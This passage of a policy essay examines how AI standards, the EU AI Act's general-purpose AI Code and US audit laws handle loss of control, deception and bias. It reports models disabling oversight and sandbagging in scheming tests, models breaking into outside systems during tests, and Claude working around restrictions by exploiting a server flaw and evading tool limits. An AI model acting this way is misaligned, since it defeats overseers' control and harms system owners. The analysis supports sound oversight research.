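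Recital 110 of the Act repeats the Bletchley phrase about "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" word for word, and attributes it to "international approaches". The Code's drafters cite the same recital as a basis for their list of risks. The phrase can therefore be traced from Bletchley to the Code's duties as clearly as any in the history of "trustworthy". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

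### What the Code asks for on loss of control

The Code came out on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the full text. The word "trustworthy" appears in the Code's statement of objectives, which repeats Article 1 of the Act, but not in the commitments on safety and security. Those commitments apply to very few companies, and the chairs wrote them on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to comply.

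The Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include a model's self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in its goals. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess this risk and three others: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers therefore cannot skip the loss-of-control assessment, even if their model looks harmless.

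A provider works out scenarios in which the risk could materialise, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also defines measurable "risk tiers", at least one of which the model has not yet reached. For loss of control, a company might base its tiers on self-copying:

| Illustrative tier | What the model can do | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
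| 1 | Fails to copy itself even with detailed help | Repeat the evaluation as the model improves |
| 2 | Succeeds in a mock data centre with weak security | Isolate the model and monitor everything it does |
| 3 | Succeeds against defences like the company's own | Stop until better safeguards are ready |

The company may proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin, for example in case its tests underestimated the model. This stopping rule is firmer than the one in the 2019 guidelines and closely follows the Seoul promises. But the company chooses the tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, much as a provider does under JTC 21's risk management draft.

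The Code is stricter about the quality of the evidence. Evaluators need suitable access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, and for most risks the Code considers at least 20 business days of evaluation appropriate. Outside evaluators must normally take part too. The provider also has to minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly to look less dangerous ("sandbagging"). Ordinary product tests assume that the product is not trying to influence the result, and none of the other texts in the table deals with the possibility that a model might.

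The Code demands much less of providers on what a model tends to do than on what it can do. It calls these tendencies "propensities" and lists "misalignment with human intent" and "lawlessness" among those that providers should consider. But providers must define their tiers by capabilities and only "may additionally" use propensities, so a company could set a careful limit on a model's ability to copy itself without setting any limit on how often it ignores instructions.

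Much of the rest resembles ordinary safety management. The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk among a company's managers and boards. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares that commitment's measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

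### Enforcement in 2026

Following the Code carries less legal weight than following a cited harmonised standard. The Code's text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, though the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory but must still meet the Act's obligations.

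The Commission's AI Office already faced a difficult case when it gained the power to enforce those obligations on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies informed the Commission before going public, according to Foo (2026).

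*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

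OpenAI and Anthropic then received more specific requests because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, what the two companies had changed in response, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. On monitoring, the Code already suggests that providers report when people can no longer easily read a model's written reasoning.

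The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because both companies' models broke out during testing and the Act exempts research activities. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Code applies to a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as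 well as from its sale and use.

The Commission's limited capacity is another constraint. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit, but in 2026 the unit had just over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers including Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results.

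### Which properties had usable tests?

In October 2024 Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues published *COMPL-AI Framework*, which translates the AI Act into technical requirements for language models and matches as many of these requirements as possible with benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They grouped the requirements under headings derived from the expert group's key requirements, then tested 12 models.

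They found usable benchmarks for general capability, bias, toxic language, robustness to small changes in the input, and resistance to some attacks. The available tests for copyright and privacy were narrow. They found no suitable benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or interrupt a system without resistance. Almost every policy list since 2018 had included explainability as a heading or topic, but six years later it still had no accepted measure.

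Tests for deception appeared soon afterwards. In December 2024 Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models a goal and a chance to pursue it covertly. Some models disabled a mechanism meant to oversee them. Some also deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that high scores would lead developers to remove their abilities. Because the situations were staged, the tests could show that a model is capable of such behaviour but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The tests also set no pass mark that a standards committee could have adopted.

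The evaluation framework by Raza and colleagues shows how far general assessments had adopted such tests by 2026. Its representative benchmarks for language models cover facts, reasoning, knowledge, attacks, toxicity, code and calibration, but none tests whether a model deceives its overseers. The framework does treat oversight as a separate dimension, defined partly as a human's ability to halt the system. An agent that scores below 0.80 on "confirmation-gating", presumably the share of sensitive actions for which it first asks permission, can get at most one point out of four for oversight. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in real deployments.

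They also discard a benchmark if too many of its questions have leaked into a model's training data. Leaked questions can inflate a model's score, but checking for them would not detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability.

### A model that works around restrictions

In practice, models may more often take unintended actions than plot against their evaluators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact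 minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that most cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task within its restrictions, it worked around them instead of stopping. The tasks Anthropic described in detail, such as searching the web and filling in forms, had nothing to do with hacking. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but real users often give unclear ones.

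| Text | Closest provision | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risks and correct nonconformities | Only against limits the company had set itself |
| NIST framework | Fail safely; be able to override the system | Yes, as voluntary advice |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Human oversight (Article 14) | Probably not, since collecting data or filling in a form is not in itself a high-risk use |
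| Code, incident reporting | Report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days | Doubtful, given the minimal impact |
| Code, near misses | Reassess the safety framework or the report on the model | Possibly, if the cases cast doubt on the company's view of the risk |

NIST's phrase about failing safely fits the behaviour best. A system fails safely if it stops when a restriction blocks its task, but not if it finds a way around the restriction.

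A stop button would have made little difference, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. The cases probably also fall short of loss of control as the Code defines it, since Anthropic could still shut Claude down, although people cannot "reliably direct" a model that evades its limits. They match two propensities on the Code's list, misalignment with human intent and acting without reasonable regard to other people's legally protected interests. A provider has to consider these as possible sources of risk but does not have to set a limit on them.

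The near-miss provision is the most useful one here because it could make a company reconsider its safety case before anyone suffers serious harm. It depends on the company finding its near misses, which takes a great deal of work. When Anthropic examined the earlier break-ins for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident, then widened the search to 481 million. None of the texts in the table sets a minimum for such searches.

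### Why the gaps exist

The vocabulary of trustworthiness is a weaker explanation for these gaps than it first appears. A committee that works through a list of characteristics may never think of a model that cheats on its own tests. But the National Research Council's old phrase "and not something else" describes Claude's workarounds rather well. The expert group and NIST also both included misaligned goals in their drafts, so "trustworthiness" could cover these problems. Disagreement among the expert group's members better explains why that group cut the topic.

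The date of drafting explains more, because the EU guidelines and ISO's main vocabulary appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few AI products could plan a long task or use a computer. But the drafting date does not explain JTC 21's 2026 drafts, which came out nearly a year after the Code and still contain nothing about deception or loss of control.

The lack of accepted tests can explain why ISO's texts have no requirements for some safety properties, because ISO does not allow requirements that nobody can verify. It cannot explain why the texts don't name those properties, since the committees kept listing explainability, which had no good test either. The Code deals with the lack of settled tests by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which leaves providers uncertain about what is enough but lets the obligation improve with the science.

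The focus on systems with an intended purpose is the best explanation for the European gap. The same legislators adopted both sets of rules in 2024 as part of the AI Act, with the stated aim of promoting "trustworthy" AI. Yet one set leaves out loss of control and the other led to a code that requires every provider to assess it, so neither the word nor the date can explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because different people wrote the detailed texts, and well-known AI safety researchers helped write the Code. But JTC 21 had to support Articles 9 to 15, and those articles concern whether a product is safe when people use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways.

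### The case for leaving them out

The omissions were right for many high-risk systems. Software that scores job applicants cannot copy itself, access a server or detect that it is being tested. A maker that had to pay for 20 days of tests for power-seeking would have less money to find out why its software rejects more women than men. A small company would also learn little from the tests, because it usually cannot inspect or retrain the general-purpose model inside its product. The model's developer can do both, so it makes sense to give the developer the duty to test.

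The argument gets weaker as more ordinary products include agents. Suppose the maker of the hiring software lets a general-purpose model look up candidates online. If a professional network blocks the search, the model might get around the block, as Claude did with restricted data. The model's developer may have tested for this, and the Code tells it to consider the software that others may build the model into, but the developer cannot foresee every product. The maker of the hiring software knows its own product, but no standard tells it to run such a test.

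Article 9 may fill part of this gap without new vocabulary, because it covers risks that are "known and reasonably foreseeable". It has been publicly known since October 2026 that a capable model may work around a restriction to finish a routine task. A provider who builds such a model into a high-risk product, and never checks what the model does when it is blocked, would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

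## What is known about the effect on audits and compliance

No published study appears to have given auditors the same AI system and changed only the wording of the standard they worked from, so the effect of the word "trustworthy" on what auditors look for is unknown. Existing studies compare whole questionnaires, count certificates or record what people think of a label.

### The same product with different forms

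*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports the closest comparison, a classroom study of 38 students from an AI ethics course. The students worked in teams of three or four, each playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. In an 80-minute class, each team filled in one of three real impact-assessment forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian Treasury Board or the US government's council of chief information officers. Each team assessed one of two imagined products that used the same video-chat model. One product let users choose whom to talk to, and the other interviewed job applicants.

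The students listed their three main concerns before and after the exercise. Afterwards, five students named stereotyping, all of whom had used Microsoft's form. Several students with the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, were worried about children.

The questions on a form therefore seem to direct people's attention. The product seems to as well. Students with the job interviewer more often chose fairness as the most urgent value, while the others more often chose safety or human autonomy. But Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and the students had no working product to inspect. The forms also differed in format and content, so the study cannot isolate the effect of vocabulary. A US form titled "trustworthy AI" but with no question about children probably would not have prompted the same worry.

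Other comparisons rely on opinions. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), eight practitioners and five compliance experts judged a new template more complete than a baseline. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a questionnaire in which users compare a new framework with other audit processes, for example on how easy it is to learn. An auditor can still miss a serious fault when using a form they consider thorough and easy to use.

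In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied an audit catalogue to a real system, an art installation that changes a film's plot according to the viewer's facial expression. The catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), comes from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions and derives its audit criteria from them.

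The first assessment found too little data to check whether the system worked equally well for people of different ages and ethnic groups. The team switched to data sets that recorded age and ethnicity, and made the model more accurate. Technical tests also revealed reliability problems that a document review could have missed.

In this case, a text about trustworthiness led to better software. But any catalogue that required results by age and ethnic group would have exposed the missing data, whatever its title. Autischer and colleagues had no second team working from a catalogue on "quality" or "safety" for comparison. They also assessed their own system and, for lack of time, covered only reliability and fairness.

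### How many organisations have a certificate?

Data on certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, are poor. Aventra Group, a technology company in Malaysia, said in October 2026 that fewer than 400 organisations worldwide were certified. The figure comes from *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release about Aventra's own new certificate, so the company had an interest in making the group look exclusive.

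The ISO Survey, a yearly count of certificates, should be more reliable. The latest edition is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, according to *ISO Survey 2025* from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. The survey counts only certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025 and came from certifiers accredited by members of the association's recognition arrangement. It found more than 3.28 million certificates, about 1.6 million of them for ISO 9001, the general quality standard. Global ACI highlights totals for the three largest standards, which do not include ISO/IEC 42001.

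For comparison, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 had 96,709 certificates in the 2024 survey, according to Global STD (2025). Even if Aventra's figure is too low by a factor of ten, ISO/IEC 42001 would have only about 4% as many. Such a small share is unsurprising for a new standard. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making language-model applications accountable, calls the evidence on adoption "thin" because accredited certification only began in 2024 and 2025.

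A high number of certificates would also be weak evidence that the word "trustworthy" had an effect, because it appears in the standard's introduction and guidance but not in its requirements. Customer demand is a more likely reason to get certified. Companies that only use AI internally have no AI buyers to reassure, and certification is less common among them, according to *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* by BDO, an accounting and advisory firm.

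Aventra's press release says its certification lets clients "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that would otherwise take months. If clients did that, certification could reduce scrutiny of the product, because their own review might have been the only outside check on whether the software works.

In Europe the certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certified company will have done much of the work needed to meet the European standards.

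### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and is meant to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability (IEC, 2025).

The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* explains that an accreditation body checks the certifier by watching it carry out an audit and reviewing its methods and the competence of its audit teams. The accreditation body repeats this every year. The certified organisation also has an audit every year, and its certificate usually lasts three years, according to Dhiman.

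All this should make audits more alike, but there seem to be no published figures on how often two accredited certifiers agree about the same organisation. Some countries have few certifiers to compare. Canada accredited its first in 2025, as Sartoretto (2025) reports in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*. The joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four as of September 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*.

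### What firms say about NIST and the EU guidelines

Use of NIST's framework is even harder to count, because nobody certifies compliance with it. A survey relies on companies' own descriptions, and a company that says it "uses the framework" may have tested its systems against dozens of NIST's outcomes or merely copied the seven characteristics into a policy. Dhiman's description of the framework as widely adopted is a general impression, not a measurement.

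For *Trust in AI* (2025), the British standards body BSI polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries in February 2025 and repeated the poll in August. Broad polls like this can record what leaders think of AI governance in general, but they cannot show whether an engineer ran a particular test because of NIST. BSI also sells certification, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

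Interviews give more detail on the EU guidelines, though from very few people. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for an hour each. They recruited people in technical and non-technical jobs through their own networks, but no machine-learning engineers. The table shows how many participants raised each point.

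| Point raised | Participants, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Explaining AI models is a key challenge | 13 |
| Standards for trustworthy AI are lacking | 11 |
| Firms have to take other companies' compliance on blind faith | 10 |
| Nobody tests systematically for bias | 6 |
| The effect of the AI Act is confusing | 5 |
| ISO standards are no longer enough without real-time technical checks | 3 |
| Auditors face financial pressure to approve compliance | 2 |

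The researchers sorted the findings under headings based on the EU's seven key requirements, so the study does not show that the firms organise their own work around the guidelines. The researchers had to adjust the headings to fit the answers. They moved fairness and bias into a section on accountability and compliance because participants generally discussed them with those topics.

In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) make an argument that agrees with the complaint about missing standards. They point out that developers had trouble turning the EU's data protection law into software, and expect the same with the AI Act because it does not come with techniques and guidelines for them. If they are right, two firms that sincerely follow the same guidelines could do quite different things.

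### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly "bias audit" of certain software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. The city chose a term it could define with arithmetic. An independent auditor must calculate "impact ratios" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

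To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a retailer uses the same software to fill two kinds of job:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
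| Shop assistant | 120 of 300 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Data analyst | 12 of 200 (6%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 132 of 500 (26.4%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.88 |

Women are much less likely than men to get either job, and both ratios are below 0.8, the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US discrimination law. The combined ratio is above 0.8 only because most of the women applied for the easier job to get. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the city's guidance does not distinguish between the two calculations, and its worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

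Two auditors with the same data and the same grouping should get the same ratio, but they might not reach the same verdict on trustworthiness. The trade-off is a very narrow audit. It does not cover age or disability, or whether the software picks people who are good at the job. It also leaves out the test described in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), in which an auditor changes an applicant's race in the data and checks whether the recommendation changes. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Gemma Galdon Clavell and Rubén González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, list further problems with the choice of groups and metrics and with the reliability of the data.

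*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) draws on experience with bias audits in New York. It proposes explicit criteria for each part of an audit and gives examples of how to judge the evidence. This would bring the advantage of a defined test to questions that auditors cannot answer with a single ratio.

### Few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers responded to the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and gave employers a chance to correct mistakes. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Eleven employers had published both.

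The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that condition. Of 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a lawbreaker from a company with nothing to report.

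Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can comply by publishing it, but publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer not to publish and to risk the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

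The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city mishandled complaints and reviewed compliance inaccurately.

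*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that New York City found one problem in a check of 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. If these figures are correct, the law's wording cannot explain the difference, because both groups applied the same law. The officials' skill and effort may therefore have a much larger effect than the word "trustworthy".

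The law is a useful contrast with ISO/IEC 42001, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of the metric. The law makes audits compulsory and public, whereas the standard is voluntary and lets a company keep most results private. These differences could also explain any difference in the audits.

### Experiments on terms and labels

Psychologists have tested the effects of wording, though not on auditors. In two experiments with 397 and 622 people, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described automated decision systems with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term changed how complex people thought a system was and, in some cases, how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

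Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) studied certification labels through 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. A label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. Interviewees found labels helpful for worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about a system's performance were harder to settle with a label.

Both studies measured perception, not audit practice. Members of the public who read a short description have little to judge by except its wording, while auditors examine clauses, test results and logs, and must give reasons for their findings. Wording might affect auditors much less, or only where a clause leaves them a lot of discretion.

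The label study helps explain customer demand. If labels make people more willing to use a product, a company has a reason to pay for a label even if the audit doesn't change the product.

### Legal rewards in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 law against unlawful discrimination by high-risk AI systems offered companies a legal reason to follow a framework. A company that discovered and corrected its own violation could defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The state postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

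The defence could therefore have affected court cases for a few months at most. Some companies may have adopted a framework in advance, and a survey comparing firms in Colorado with similar firms elsewhere could have detected that. Such a survey would be hard to do now, since many of the firms sell in every state and would not have kept a separate policy for Colorado.

The Colorado law accepted both NIST's framework, which is about "trustworthy" AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, whose controls use "responsible". A company could therefore have earned the same protection with either vocabulary.

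Texas has had a similar defence since January 2026, in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. A company that finds the violation through testing, such as having staff deliberately attack the system, can use the defence without following a framework.

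Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires. If NIST removed a recommended test from the profile, a company could skip the test and still qualify, but changing only the profile's title would not change the requirements.

Texas also treats discrimination differently from New York. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The retailer's ratio of 0.60 for data analysts would be embarrassing in New York, but would not by itself establish a violation of the Texas law. A company concerned only with liability in Texas would have less reason to calculate the ratio, however strongly its framework recommended fairness.

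### Telling the influences apart

The word "trustworthiness", a metric, a legal reward and customer demand can each lead a company to undergo the same audit, but each should leave different evidence.

| Influence | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The word "trustworthy" | Auditors with identical clauses ask for different evidence when the title changes | None |
| A defined metric | Audits report the same calculation and neglect what it leaves out | The published audits in New York fit this |
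| A legal reward | Firms adopt a framework when a law rewards it, and lose interest after a repeal | Colorado's defence had too little time, and Texas's is new |
| Customer demand | Firms that sell AI get certified more often than firms that only use it | BDO reports this pattern, but gives an adviser's impression |

The evidence is strongest for the metric, because New York's auditors had no obvious reason to calculate these ratios in this way except that the city required it. Customer demand plausibly explains the certificates, but BDO and Aventra both have a commercial interest in saying so. A proper test would compare certification rates among firms of similar size in the same sector.

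### An experiment that could isolate the word

Researchers could test the word's effect on audits by giving many auditors the same case. Suppose a city uses software to decide which tenants' repair requests are urgent. The researchers would prepare a working copy, its documentation and its logs, and hide 12 faults in them. Some faults, such as a lower success rate for requests written in Polish, would match well-known characteristics. Others would not appear on the usual lists. For example, the software might recognise test requests and handle them more carefully than real ones.

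A computer would randomly assign each auditor one of three versions of a standard, titled "Requirements for trustworthy AI", "Requirements for safe AI" or "Requirements for high-quality AI". The introduction would use the same adjective as the title, and the clauses would be identical in all three versions. At least a few clauses would have to leave room for judgement, such as "the organisation shall identify relevant risks", because the title could hardly matter if every clause specified an exact test. All the auditors would have the same time, pay and instructions about the law.

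Half of the auditors in each group would also receive a defined metric, such as the share of urgent requests in each language that the software correctly marks as urgent. The researchers could then compare the effect of the word with that of the metric, and check whether auditors with a metric find the language problem more often but miss more of the other faults.

The main result would be the number of hidden faults each auditor finds. The researchers should also record which documents and tests the auditor requests, how long each check takes, and whether the city passes. Someone should then remove the adjective from the reports and give them to scorers who don't know which version each auditor had. In the study behind *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers foresee harms, three raters likewise scored each harm without knowing which tool had produced it.

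Disagreement among experts is the main practical problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated the same AI responses. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was below 0.40 for every factor and 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The experts differed systematically because they held different views about what AI should do for patients. With only a few auditors per version, such differences could easily look like an effect of the title.

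The researchers would need roughly 190 auditors, about 63 for each of the three versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one fault. This assumes that auditors find six of the 12 faults on average, with a standard deviation of two. There may not be that many auditors with experience of ISO/IEC 42001 who are willing to take part, but the researchers could recruit information-security auditors and give them all the same training. If they found no difference with 190 auditors, they could reasonably conclude that any effect was probably small, at least for this kind of system.

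Legal rewards and customer demand mostly affect managers, who decide whether to pay for an audit. A separate experiment could show managers a realistic offer of certification and randomly vary whether a large customer requires the certificate, whether it provides a legal defence, and whether it includes the word "trustworthy". Their answers would be hypothetical, so the researchers should compare them with actual purchases where possible.

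Testing auditors would still miss any influence the word has on the people who write standards. Johnson and Heidari found that people raised the concerns they were asked about on their form, so the word may matter most when a committee chooses the questions. To test this, researchers could ask small groups of engineers, lawyers and consumer representatives to draft requirements for making the repair software "trustworthy" in some groups and "safe" or "high-quality" in others. New auditors would then work from the drafts, with the adjectives removed. If auditors using the drafts about trustworthiness found different faults, while the change of title in the first experiment made no difference, the word would be influencing audits through the clauses that committees write.
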